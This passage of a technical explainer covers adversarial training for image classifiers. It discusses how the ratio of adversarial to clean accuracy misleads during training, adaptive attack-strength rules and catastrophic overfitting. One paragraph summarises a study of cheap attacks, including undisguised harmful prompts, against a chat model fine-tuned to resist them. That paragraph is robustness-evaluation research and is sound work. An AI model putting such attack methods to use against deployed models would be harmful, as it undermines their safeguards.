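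The choice of replacement for the true label matters in training. Kurakin and colleagues compared models after 90,000 training steps by testing them with ordinary FGSM at a budget of 8. A model trained on FGSM with predicted labels reached 40.9% accuracy, little better than the 37.9% of a model trained without attacks. A model trained on attacks targeting a random class reached 76.5%, slightly above its clean accuracy of 76.4%. Its ratio was therefore just over 1, although its training attack had never used the true label.

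Wang and Zhang found a much clearer case on CIFAR-10. A network trained on least-likely-class examples, without a random start, scored 92.6% on clean images, 97.9% under FGSM and 0% under a seven-step attack. Their FGSM-trained network scored 55.2% on clean images, 99.1% under FGSM and again 0% under seven steps. Its ratio was 1.80, partly because it had trained only on attacked images and did poorly on clean ones.

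Another explanation covers leaks in models whose training attack did not use true labels. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, compared the gradient at each clean image with the gradient after an FGSM step. In an adversarially trained network, the correlation between the two became slightly negative at budgets between about 1 and 3. The direction that first raised the loss had begun to lower it, so a larger step made the image easier to classify. Such a network could resist FGSM without using any label information.

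The evidence does not clearly favour either explanation. The negative correlation was small, and Na and colleagues averaged it over only 128 images. Wang and Zhang also tested their FGSM-trained network on FGSM images made with a different, undefended network, and accuracy fell from 99.1% to 56.2%, close to the clean figure. The perturbation helped only when it came from the network's own gradients. This result fits both a network that recognises its own pattern and one whose loss falls along its own gradient direction. In both cases, the attack no longer finds the perturbations that would fool the model.

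Adding a random start stopped the leaking in Wang and Zhang's CIFAR-10 experiment at a budget of 8. The FGSM-trained network then scored 89.8% on clean images, 55.8% under FGSM and 46.4% under a seven-step attack. Wang and Zhang still saw leaking when they trained with budgets of 12 or 16.

### Why a ratio just below 1 proves little

The least-likely-class attack kept Kurakin and colleagues' ratio below 1 on ImageNet, but the model was not robust. They tested the adversarially trained model and an ordinary one under three attacks. At a budget of 16, the two multi-step attacks each took 20 steps of size 1. One pushed away from the true label and the other towards the least likely class. Dividing the reported accuracies gives these ratios:

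| Attack at a budget of 16 | Adversarially trained | Ordinarily trained |
|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| 20 steps away from the true label | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 20 steps towards the least likely class | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Adversarial training raised the ratio from 0.38 to 0.95 under the one-step attack used in training, but made almost no difference under the multi-step attacks, the strongest of which reduced accuracy to 1.5%. The attack gap for the one-step attack was therefore at least 72 points, but a training log would have shown only the high ratio.

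In the one-step results, accuracy under attack rose from 73.5% to 74.5% as the budget grew from 2 to 8, which was already a warning sign. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because a budget of 8 allows every perturbation that a budget of 2 does. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes this test in its checklist, since a larger budget should make an attack succeed more often. It also advises checking that multi-step attacks beat single-step ones, and warns that testing a model only with its training attack is likely to overestimate robustness. That warning applies to any ratio from the training loop, because it is always measured with the training attack.

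MeanSparse Swin-L, a large recent ImageNet model, gives a sense of how high a realistic ratio can be. Bunzel lists its accuracy as 78.80% on clean images and 62.12% under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255, a ratio of 0.79. The adversarially trained Inception model had similar clean accuracy but was much less robust. At the same budget, its ratio was 0.95 under the one-step attack used in training and 0.10 under the stronger multi-step version.

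Low ratios are more informative than high ones. An attack can only overestimate robust accuracy, so the measured ratio is an upper bound on the worst-case ratio for the same images. If it is 0.2, at most a fifth of the images the model classifies correctly are robust at that budget. This assumes the attack stays within the budget. If a scaling error lets it change pixels too much, the ratio will be too low.

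### Does the ratio predict robustness?

No published study appears to test whether the accuracy ratio during training predicts a model's robust accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues did not try to use the ratio for prediction. The closest evidence concerns related measurements.

The largest comparison is Kim and colleagues' study of 1,344 models. It tested how well a range of measures, calculated on the training images after training, ranked the models by generalisation gap. Average loss on PGD-attacked training images was among the best. Its rank correlation with the gap was −0.78, so in roughly nine out of ten pairs of models, the one with the lower loss had the larger gap. A model with a very low loss on these images probably also has a high training ratio, which is a reason to be cautious about high ratios.

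The correlation partly reflects the choice of models. Kim and colleagues included some models trained without attacks, which should have high losses under PGD and almost no robustness on training or test images, and so almost no gap between the two. When they compared only models trained by the same method, the correlation weakened to an average of −0.58 and varied widely between methods. The models that did best on test images had moderate losses, between 0.5 and 1.0, which suggests that driving the training loss too low may reduce robustness on new data.

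Kim and colleagues also measured how much a model's output probabilities differed between clean and attacked images. This measure is similar to the ratio, which approaches 1 when the attack makes little difference. Models with smaller differences tended to have larger generalisation gaps, with a correlation of −0.45. No measure predicted the gap perfectly, but the most consistent was the size of the loss gradient with respect to the input. Models with larger gradients tended to have smaller gaps.

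Results for language models are more encouraging. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (2025) compared low-compute attacks with a more compute-intensive ensemble of attacks on versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, after between 1 and 300 steps of fine-tuning meant to make it harder to attack. As fine-tuning continued, success rates for the low-compute attacks and the ensemble generally fell together. Sending undisguised harmful prompts ranked the versions best, although it took many prompts because few succeeded. This supports using low-compute attacks to compare versions of a model, but the success rates came from separate tests, so they do not show that a ratio from an adversarial training loop would work as well.

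### Reading the ratio in practice

The table lists the main explanations for each pattern and the measurements that can distinguish them. Two of the explanations are forms of overfitting. In robust overfitting, robust accuracy gradually falls on new data while it keeps rising on training data. In catastrophic overfitting, a model suddenly loses robustness to multi-step attacks during single-step training but still appears to resist the training attack.

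| Ratio | Possible causes | Measurements that separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The model is not robust; the budget is too large for it to learn; the attack exceeds the budget | The largest change to any pixel value, to check the budget; then clean accuracy, and the same attack with a smaller budget |
| High but below 1 | The model is robust; the attack is too weak; robustness is limited to the training images | PGD with more steps on the same images, to detect an attack gap; the same PGD attack on held-out images, to detect a generalisation gap |
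| Slowly rising | The model is becoming more robust; clean accuracy is falling; the attack is losing strength; robust overfitting | Clean and adversarial accuracy plotted separately; multi-step PGD on fixed sets of training and held-out images after each epoch |
| Jumping within an epoch | Catastrophic overfitting; a cut in the learning rate; a change in the attack or batch-normalisation settings | Multi-step PGD on the same images, using weights saved before and after the jump; the log of changes to settings |
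| Above 1 | Label leaking; a step that overshoots; a bug in the attack; clean and adversarial counts that are not comparable | A recount with the same images, weights and mode; if the ratio is still above 1, multi-step PGD with a random start and a check of the gradients |

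## Using the signal to adjust the strength of the training attack

An attack with fixed settings becomes easier to resist as the model learns. In *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) argue that such an attack ends up training the model mainly against weak perturbations, leaving it less robust to strong ones.

A strong attack also seems to help little at the start of training. In *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD-10, then tested the finished model on adversarial images generated with its weights from earlier epochs. It classified the images from the first epochs about as well as clean ones. Both results suggest starting with a weak attack and strengthening it during training. Accuracy on the adversarial images is an obvious signal for when to strengthen it.

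### A simple control rule

The loop below starts with a one-step attack and adds a step after any epoch in which the ratio was above a threshold. A and C are the numbers of correct predictions on adversarial and clean images, and N is the number of images.

```
steps = 1
for each epoch:
    A = C = N = 0
    for each batch (x, y):
        x_adv = PGD(model, x, y, steps)
        add this batch's counts to A, C and N
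        update the weights using x_adv
    if A/C > threshold and C/N > floor and steps < max_steps:
        steps = steps + 1
```

This is a feedback loop in which an extra attack step lowers adversarial accuracy, the ratio drops below the threshold, and the attack stays the same until training raises the ratio back to the threshold. The step size has to be large enough for the steps together to reach the edge of the perturbation budget, or a one-step attack will be much weaker than intended.

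You can use the rule without knowing whether a high ratio comes from a weak attack or a robust model, because another step helps if the attack is weak and does little harm beyond wasting some computation if the model is robust. However, the rule is too slow to catch the sudden collapse of single-step training, which can be over before the epoch ends.

The rule includes a floor on clean accuracy because the ratio can be high before a model has learned much. With a threshold of 0.65 and no floor, the rule would have strengthened the attack after the first epoch of Rice and colleagues' run, when the ratio was 0.71. A threshold on adversarial accuracy alone avoids this, since adversarial accuracy in that epoch was only about 20%.

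Controlling the ratio also makes it less useful as a measurement. If the rule keeps the ratio near 0.6 throughout training, we learn little about the model from a reading of 0.6 and more from the number of attack steps needed to keep it there.

### Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training

The closest published method to this rule is Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training (DEAT), from *Gradient-Guided Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). It builds on Shafahi and colleagues' "free" training, which uses each backward pass to compute gradients for both the weights and the image. The training loop updates the weights, moves the perturbation one step and runs the same batch again. Each run is called a replay, and more replays give a stronger attack.

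Free training uses the same number of replays throughout. DEAT starts with one, which amounts to ordinary training because the perturbation has not yet moved from its starting point. At the end of each epoch, it adds a replay if a criterion is met, and Wang and colleagues first tried two simple ones. DEAT-3 adds a replay every three epochs. DEAT-40% adds one whenever training accuracy is above 40%, a figure they chose because adversarially trained models in their experiments ended only slightly above it. Once the perturbations start to move, this training accuracy is a form of adversarial accuracy, not divided by clean accuracy.

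They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet-18, a fairly small network, using short runs of 10 to 12 epochs.

| Training method | Clean | PGD-100 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEAT-3 | 80.09% | 42.94% | 5.8 |
| DEAT-40% | 79.52% | 42.81% | 5.6 |
| FGSM with random start | 78.45% | 43.86% | 5.6 |
| Free training, 4 replays | 78.46% | 43.97% | 7.8 |
| PGD-7 | 70.90% | 43.17% | 15.1 |

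DEAT-40% came within 0.4 points of PGD-7's accuracy under attack, had much higher clean accuracy, and trained in little more than a third of the time. But PGD-7 does badly in such short runs, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. When trained for 50 epochs, it reached 49.03% accuracy under attack.

The other rows are less favourable to the signal. DEAT-3, which adds a replay every three epochs regardless of accuracy, worked as well as DEAT-40%. FGSM with a random start, which never changes its attack, took the same time as DEAT-40% and scored a point higher under PGD-100. On the larger Wide-ResNet-34, DEAT-40% beat DEAT-3 by 45.03% to 44.39% in slightly less time, but FGSM with a random start reached 45.45%.

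### Would a ratio threshold transfer better?

Wang and colleagues manually lowered the threshold from 40% to 20% for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The resulting model classified only 26.01% of test images correctly under FGSM, so its training accuracy on attacked images may never have reached 40%.

Dividing by clean accuracy might make a threshold easier to reuse, because a harder dataset lowers both accuracies. The published figures allow a rough test. With Wide-ResNet-34, final clean test accuracy was 81.49% for DEAT-40% on CIFAR-10 and 54.42% for DEAT-20% on CIFAR-100:

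$$\frac{40}{81.49} \approx 0.49 \qquad\qquad \frac{20}{54.42} \approx 0.37$$

One fixed ratio would not have matched both thresholds, but it would have come closer than one fixed accuracy, because the accuracy thresholds differ by a factor of 2 and the ratios by a factor of about 1.3.

This arithmetic mixes thresholds for training images with clean accuracy on test images, measured at the end of training instead of when the rule was applied. The thresholds are also round numbers picked by hand. A ratio of 0.49 on CIFAR-100 would mean a threshold of about 27%, which might have worked as well as 20%.

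### Gradient magnitude instead of accuracy

To avoid choosing a threshold for each dataset, Wang and colleagues replaced accuracy with the size of the loss gradient at the adversarial examples. The attack already computes this gradient, so summing the absolute values of its entries to measure its size takes almost no extra time.

Their justification is a bound on how sharply the loss surface can bend. It needs two assumptions. The first is that the gradient changes at a limited rate, so that for some constant S and any two inputs a and b,

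$$\|\nabla_x L(a) - \nabla_x L(b)\|_1 \le S\,\|a-b\|_\infty$$

The left side adds up the differences between the two gradients, and the right side uses the largest change to any one input value. The second assumption is that the loss has a stationary point x\*, where the gradient is zero, within the perturbation budget. Now let a be the adversarial example x′ and let b be x\*. The gradient at x\* vanishes. Both points lie within ε of the original image, so they are at most 2ε apart, and

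$$\|\nabla_x L(x')\|_1 \le 2\varepsilon S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad S \ge \frac{\|\nabla_x L(x')\|_1}{2\varepsilon}$$

The published version also divides by the number of input values. That makes the bound looser than it needs to be but doesn't affect the rule, because that number is constant.

A large gradient at x′ therefore means that the loss surface bends sharply somewhere. Wang and colleagues also take it as a sign that the attack has not reached a maximum, where the gradient would be zero. They take a small gradient as a sign of a good adversarial example and a smooth loss surface.

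The bound only partly supports this. It is a lower limit on S, so a small gradient does not show that the surface is smooth. The worst perturbation may also lie at the edge of the budget, where the gradient need not be zero. For a linear model, the gradient at the worst perturbation is no smaller than at the original image. The gradient can also be tiny on a poor adversarial example, such as an image that the model classifies correctly with high confidence.

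The resulting method, M-DEAT, uses the sum of gradient magnitudes over all training images in an epoch:

1. After the first epoch, increase the replays from one to two.
2. After the second epoch, set the threshold to γ times that epoch's sum, with γ equal to 1 or 1.01.
3. After each later epoch, if the sum is above the threshold, add a replay and reset the threshold to γ times the new sum.

On CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, M-DEAT reached 43.38% under PGD-100 in 6.0 minutes, slightly better than either hand-set criterion. On CIFAR-100, it reached 24.33% without requiring a new threshold, compared with 22.29% for DEAT-20%. But M-DEAT took 52.9 minutes, while DEAT-20% took 33.4 minutes and FGSM with a random start reached 24.17% in 41.6 minutes.

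M-DEAT had a clearer advantage over FGSM in 50-epoch runs on CIFAR-10, scoring 47.81% against 45.77%, but it took two and a half times as long. Wang and colleagues also used the gradient rule to choose the number of steps in other training methods, again over 50 epochs.

| Method | PGD-100, fixed steps | PGD-100, gradient rule | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | 49.03% | 49.12% | 9% |
| TRADES | 51.48% | 51.19% | 26% |
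| MART | 54.23% | 48.98% | 65% |

For PGD-7 and TRADES, the rule saved time with almost no loss of robustness. For PGD-7, the time was saved in the early epochs, before the number of steps rose to the usual seven. For MART, which puts extra weight on misclassified images, the rule saved more time but lowered accuracy under attack by more than 5 points. The rule needs no dataset-specific threshold, but these results show that it does not reliably find the right attack strength. The gradient sum also rises sharply when single-step training collapses, so it can be used to detect the collapse.

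### Reusing earlier perturbations

Adding steps makes each batch take longer, so Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, strengthened a single-step attack by giving it a better starting point. They used attack success rate to measure the quality of training examples and tracked it over 110 epochs on CIFAR-10. The rate fell sharply at epoch 20 with plain FGSM training and at epoch 74 with a random start. In both cases, accuracy under PGD-10 dropped to zero when the success rate fell. Neither the success rate nor PGD-10 accuracy dropped this way with two-step PGD.

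Two-step PGD is the same as FGSM started from the result of an earlier FGSM step. Jia and colleagues therefore saved the perturbations from earlier in training and used them as starting points, which avoids computing the first step again. A perturbation that fooled the model one epoch ago will often still partly fool it, because the weights have not changed much. One step from there with the current gradient usually produces a stronger example than one step from random noise. In effect, the attack takes many steps on each image over many epochs.

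They tried three sources for the starting point: the previous batch, the same image in the previous epoch, and a running sum of the image's gradient signs over all earlier epochs. The running sum worked best. With η as the starting perturbation and G as the sum, each epoch computes

$$g = \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big), \qquad \delta = \Pi(\eta + \alpha g)$$

$$G \leftarrow 0.3\,G + g, \qquad \eta \leftarrow \Pi\big(\eta + \alpha\,\text{sign}(G)\big)$$

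The model trains on x + δ, and the new η is the starting point for the next epoch. This requires storing values for every pixel of every training image, which is manageable for CIFAR-10 but not for ImageNet. There, Jia and colleagues used perturbations from the previous batch, even though these belong to different images.

They also added a penalty to the loss for any difference between the model's outputs at the start and the end of the attack. Their results without the penalty show how much each part contributed. The figures are accuracies under AutoAttack at the end of training, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

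| Starting point | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.00% | 46.80% |
| Running sum of earlier gradients | 43.26% | 49.00% |

Either change alone prevented the collapse. With the penalty in place, the better starting point added 2.2 points. The full method took 73 minutes and matched PGD training, which reached 48.93% in 265 minutes. A single-step attack can therefore stay effective without extra gradient computations. The results do not show that better starting points are necessary, since the penalty prevented the collapse even with a random start.

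### Using the ratio itself during training

A follow-up paper, *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), computes the accuracy ratio itself (adversarial accuracy divided by clean accuracy) during training and uses it in two ways.

The first method multiplies each new gradient sign by one minus the ratio before adding it to the running sum, so gradients from attacks that often fooled the model count for more. Without the output penalty, the resulting model reached 44.92% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 43.99% for the best unweighted model in the 2022 paper. With the penalty, the weighting made almost no difference (49.02% against 49.00%).

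The second use is in weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the model's weights and uses the average as the final model. After each update,

$$\text{average} \leftarrow \kappa \times \text{average} + (1-\kappa) \times \text{current weights}$$

where κ is typically 0.999. If training collapses, the average gradually fills with weights that have no robustness. Jia and colleagues treat a high ratio as a sign of poor adversarial examples, and hence of weights that should count for less. When the ratio is above a threshold ν, they multiply κ by the ratio divided by ν, so that the average changes more slowly.

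As written, this formula makes κ greater than 1 when the ratio exceeds ν by more than about 0.1%. The current weights would then have a negative coefficient in the average. Capping κ at 1 avoids this, and the average stops changing while the ratio is too high.

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using FGSM with a random start, and the training collapsed. Ordinary weight averaging ended at 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, while averaging controlled by the ratio ended at 46.57%. This is direct evidence that the ratio can be useful during training, at least for excluding bad weights. The method still requires a threshold, and it would also exclude weights whose ratio is high because the model is robust.

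### Letting the budget follow the model

The methods described so far keep the perturbation budget fixed. Yu and colleagues argue that the budget should change too, because the same budget is harder for some networks than for others. In their experiments with a budget of 8/255, larger networks had larger gaps between clean and robust accuracy, and Wu and colleagues' width experiment showed a similar pattern. The largest usable budget also depends on the network. At 40/255, training failed for PreAct-ResNet-18 but worked for the much larger Wide-ResNet-34-10.

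Their method, Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training, sets a target for the loss on each attacked image and lets the budget vary:

1. If the loss on the unaltered image already meets the target, use the image as it is.
2. Otherwise, raise the budget by 2/255 and take up to three PGD steps.
3. Repeat step 2 until the loss reaches the target or the budget reaches a set maximum.

A typical target loss was 1.5, which means the model gives the correct class a probability of about 22%. As the model becomes more robust, the attack needs a larger budget to reach the same loss. Training failed to converge with targets above 2.2. A model that gives ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.3, so such a target would require the attack to make the model's predictions almost uniform on nearly every training image.

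The rule weakens the attack on images that are easy to attack, and if the maximum is above 8/255, it can also strengthen the attack on the others. Yu and colleagues tested both effects on PreAct-ResNet-18, always with a test budget of 8/255. Ratios are in brackets.

| Training attack | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of 8 | 82.02% | 52.59% (0.64) | 48.23% (0.59) |
| Maximum 8, target loss 1.5 | 82.97% | 52.87% (0.64) | 45.54% (0.55) |
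| Maximum 14, target loss 1.7 | 76.37% | 56.31% (0.74) | 48.86% (0.64) |
| Maximum 20, target loss 1.5 | 71.89% | 56.11% (0.78) | 45.96% (0.64) |

With a maximum of 8, the rule can only weaken the attack. Accuracy under PGD-20 held steady, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 2.7 points, a drop that the PGD ratio would not have revealed.

Larger maximum budgets narrowed the gap as intended, but mostly by lowering clean accuracy. With a maximum of 14, accuracy rose 0.6 points under AutoAttack and fell 5.7 points on clean images. With a maximum of 20, the model had a higher ratio than the baseline but was less accurate on both measures. The method's clearer benefit was reducing robust overfitting. The table shows each run's best checkpoint, but by the last epoch the baseline had fallen to 42.88% under AutoAttack, while the model with a maximum of 14 still reached 47.17%.

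### Following a fixed schedule

A simpler option is to decide in advance how the attack will strengthen. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, did this for networks that were pretrained on a large dataset without attacks and then fine-tuned to be robust on a new task. Over 50 epochs, the attack budget stays at zero for the first 12, rises linearly until epoch 37, then stays at its full value. If the full value is 8/255, the budget at epoch 20 is about 2.6/255.

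Using the full budget from the start often prevented these networks from learning the new task at all. The table shows results for Swin, an image transformer, learning to identify 100 types of aircraft with a budget of 4/255. The attack is a ten-step variant of PGD with an automatic step size.

| Budget during fine-tuning | Clean | Under attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full from the start | 7.70% | 4.80% | 0.62 |
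| Fixed schedule | 73.80% | 32.00% | 0.43 |

The schedule greatly improved both clean and adversarial accuracy, but the failed model trained without it had the higher ratio. A controller that strengthened the attack whenever the ratio exceeded 0.5 would have made the failing run even harder, unless it also checked clean accuracy.

Across six pretrained networks and five datasets, the schedule improved clean accuracy in every case. At a budget of 8/255, it also improved accuracy under attack in 28 of 30 cases. At 4/255, training with the full budget from the start gave higher accuracy under attack in 9 of 30 cases.

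Ngnawé and colleagues also tried a signal-controlled version, which waits until clean validation accuracy levels off and then raises the attack budget steadily until the end of training. In all 12 comparisons, this version was less accurate under attack than the fixed schedule, by between 2.2 and 7.4 points. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the signal-controlled version, because it reaches the full budget only at the end, while the fixed schedule trains at full budget for 13 epochs. Ngnawé and colleagues also chose the fixed schedule's timing, epochs 12 and 37, after measuring how long earlier runs took to learn the task.

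How gradually to introduce the attack seems to depend on the setting. In Ngnawé and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, an abrupt switch from no attack to the full budget destroyed accuracy for the rest of the run unless it came very early. Gupta and colleagues, training from scratch, switched abruptly from clean images to PGD-10 once the training loss had flattened. This worked well if the switch came before the first cut in the learning rate, and it reduced training time to as little as 38% of the usual.

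### Newer rules from 2026

Recent methods rely less on average accuracy and more on what happens within the attack. SORA, from Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, adjusts the step size of a single-step attack. It compares the slope of the loss along the attack direction before and after the step. If v is the slope after the step divided by the slope before it, the next batch uses a maximum step size of

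$$\alpha^* = \min\left(\alpha_{\max},\ \frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}\right)$$

In practice v is a running average over batches. If the slope falls steadily and has halved after a step of α₀, then v is 0.5 and the slope would reach zero after a step of 2α₀, which is the step the formula gives. If v is negative, the step has gone past the peak and the next one is shorter. SORA therefore shortens its step when the attack is failing, whereas a rule based only on accuracy might lengthen it and overshoot further. SORA also draws each pixel's step at random between zero and the maximum, so the model can't adapt to a single step size. Teymourian and colleagues used the same settings for every dataset and network and report that SORA consistently prevented collapse. DEAT's accuracy threshold did not transfer in this way.

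*Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varies the attack budget within each batch of 128 images according to the model's confidence in the correct class. About eight images with the lowest confidence get a budget near 4/255, about eight with the highest get one near 12/255, and the rest get 8/255. In a preliminary experiment, cutting the budget to 4/255 for only the four images with the lowest confidence in each batch raised clean accuracy by 1.06 points and PGD accuracy by 0.47. Raising the budget for low-confidence images could make training collapse.

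Their method also uses training adversarial accuracy, but to change the labels instead of the attack. It increases the weight on the correct class for each misclassified image, with a larger increase when the batch's adversarial accuracy is low. The full method reached 59.33% under PGD-50 on CIFAR-10, about 4 points above the earlier method that Zhao and colleagues based their analysis on. There is reason to be careful with that figure, because Yu and colleagues found that weakening the attack on easily fooled images left PGD accuracy intact but lowered AutoAttack accuracy.

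Some of the benefit of adaptive rules may come simply from varying the attack. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares attack strengths for agents that learn by trial and error. Agents trained at one fixed strength were robust mainly at that strength, while those trained at random strengths were robust over a wider range. An adaptive rule gave the best balance between robustness under attack and performance without one. But random variation does not always help. When Ngnawé and colleagues drew a new attack budget at random for each epoch of fine-tuning, the networks often failed to learn the task, probably because large budgets came up too early.

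## When the ratio looks good and robustness has gone

FGSM training had a poor reputation until 2020, when Wong and colleagues investigated why it so often failed. They trained a CIFAR-10 network for 30 epochs with plain FGSM at a budget of 8/255. The finished model classified 85.18% of clean images correctly, but 0.00% under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts. When they stopped training early, the model scored 71.14% on clean images and 38.86% under PGD. With further training, the model lost its robustness to PGD within a couple of epochs but still resisted FGSM.

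Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Starting the attack from a random point prevented it in their runs, and the model reached 44.01% accuracy under PGD. But when they doubled the step size to 16/255, it returned, and the model had 86.05% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under PGD.

The name "catastrophic overfitting" is slightly misleading, because robust accuracy falls to zero on the training images too. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) describe the problem in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* as overfitting to a weak attack rather than to the training data. They define it as a sudden rise in accuracy under the training attack and a simultaneous sudden fall under a stronger attack, on both training and test images.

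The timing of the collapse varies widely. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's FGSM run collapsed around epoch 13. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) reports collapses around epoch 30 with plain FGSM and epoch 180 with a random start. Accuracy under FGSM again rose rapidly as accuracy under PGD fell.

A larger budget makes a collapse more likely. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli saw it above 5/255 with plain FGSM and above 8/255 with a random start. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) lists results for ImageNet networks trained with plain FGSM. At a budget of 4/255, clean accuracy was 48.50% and accuracy under PGD was 25.86%. At 6/255, the figures were 48.55% and 0.08%, so the collapse did not show in clean accuracy.

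### The collapse batch by batch

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli resumed their run from epoch 12 to see what happens within the critical epochs. Over the next four epochs, each of 196 batches, they repeatedly tested the network with PGD-10 and with FGSM perturbations shortened to 20% or 60% of their full length. A shorter perturbation in the same direction should normally reduce accuracy less.

| Batches | Accuracy under PGD-10 | Effect of FGSM perturbations |
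|---|---|---|
| 0–140 | Still robust | Longer perturbations cause more errors |
| 140–392 | Falls to zero | Accuracy rises at every length, and length makes little difference |
| 392–784 | Stays at zero | The 20% perturbation causes the most errors |

In the middle stage, moving an image any distance along the FGSM direction barely changes the model's predictions. By the last stage, the network correctly classifies images after a full FGSM step but not after a step one fifth as large.

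Pan made the most detailed measurement, training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at a budget of 8/255 and saving the weights every 100 batches, or about every quarter of an epoch. In three runs, the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21. The table compares the last checkpoint before the collapse with the next one.

| | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
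| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the training-attack and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The cosine is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. Before the collapse, one FGSM step pointed in roughly the same direction as ten PGD steps. Afterwards, the two directions were unrelated. When Pan repeated the run with checkpoints every 25 batches, the drop in PGD accuracy took 75 batches, a fifth of an epoch.

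The images become vulnerable at different times. In the same study, 16% of the initially robust images lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median image. On these images, the model's score for the correct class tended to be only slightly higher than its next-highest score. A second, independently trained network lost robustness on the images in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

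### Why training does not restore robustness

Pan also tested whether the training loss could have pulled the weights back. Alongside each checkpoint, Pan saved a running average of the weights, which stayed at 44–46% under PGD-10 throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights w̄ to the current weights w gives a series of intermediate models:

$$w(\alpha) = \bar{w} + \alpha\,(w - \bar{w}), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

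At each point, Pan recomputed the training attack and measured the training loss and the accuracy under PGD-10. The loss never varied by more than 7.5% along a path. On the paths that ended at collapsed weights, the model lost 69% to 77% of its robustness, mostly after α passed a value between 0.6 and 0.8. The training loss was no lower at the collapsed weights than at the averaged ones.

Gradient descent moves the weights only in directions that change the loss. If v is the direction from robust to collapsed weights and η is the learning rate, the expected movement along v in one update is

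$$-\eta\,\langle \nabla_w L,\ v\rangle$$

This is close to zero when the loss is flat along v. Training therefore does almost nothing to bring the weights back, and the random noise in the updates can move them further away.

The loss may be less flat than 7.5% suggests. Pan's training recipe uses label smoothing of 0.4, which, with ten classes, sets the target probability for the correct class to 64% instead of 100%. The loss then cannot fall below about 1.44, and a uniform guess gives a loss of only 2.30. If Pan measured the loss with the same smoothing, a 7.5% change from a loss of 1.8 would cover about a sixth of the range between those two values.

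A flat path also doesn't explain what started the movement. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli saw accuracy under FGSM jump on the training images, which would normally lower the training loss, so training would tend to move the weights towards the collapsed state. Pan acknowledges that the drift in plain FGSM training has a consistent direction. The measurements are therefore better at explaining the model's failure to recover than its collapse.

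### Gradient masking

A model's gradients are masked when following them no longer leads an attack to adversarial examples that still exist. FGSM uses only one gradient, so masking makes it fail especially easily. After a collapse, FGSM still adds a full-sized perturbation, but this causes few errors, so the network is in effect training on images no harder than clean ones. That would explain why clean accuracy rises as robustness disappears.

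After a complete collapse, robust accuracy is zero on both training and new images. If the training log then shows 75%, the attack gap accounts for all 75 points.

A few more attack steps may not reveal the loss of robustness. Pan also tested the network with a three-step PGD attack with steps of 2/255. As accuracy under PGD-10 collapsed, accuracy under this weaker attack rose to 86%. Even PGD-10 can make a collapsed model look fairly robust. One collapsed checkpoint, from a modified single-step method that Pan developed, had 74.0% accuracy under FGSM and 43.2% under PGD-10 on validation images, but only 7.5% under AutoAttack.

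### What the ratio does

Few papers report the accuracy ratio during a collapse, but some give enough figures to calculate it before and after. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, trained networks at a budget of 16/255, twice the usual size. They tested the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy and the final model. The table shows their ResNet-18 results for two training attacks, FGSM from a random start and FGSM from a running sum of earlier gradients. Jia and colleagues had found the second method stable at 8/255.

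| Dataset and starting point | Clean accuracy | FGSM accuracy | Ratio | PGD-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random | 54.69% → 80.80% | 34.31% → 76.62% | 0.63 → 0.95 | 26.01% → 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100, random | 30.40% → 39.40% | 14.78% → 47.41% | 0.49 → 1.20 | 11.74% → 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, earlier gradients | 30.83% → 88.07% | 25.69% → 80.03% | 0.83 → 0.91 | 23.09% → 11.40% |
| CIFAR-100, earlier gradients | 22.18% → 67.40% | 14.51% → 54.74% | 0.65 → 0.81 | 12.57% → 1.33% |

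The ratio rose in every case, but by very different amounts. In the third row it rose by only 0.08, because clean accuracy nearly tripled along with FGSM accuracy. PGD-10 greatly overestimated the robustness of the final model in that row, whose accuracy fell to 0.08% under AutoAttack.

These are not exactly the ratios a training loop would have recorded. The two checkpoints can be many epochs apart, so some of the change comes from ordinary learning, and the FGSM test differs from both training attacks. Zhao and colleagues report that after a collapse, accuracy on the training images was at least as high with the attack as without it, so the training ratio would have been about 1 or higher.

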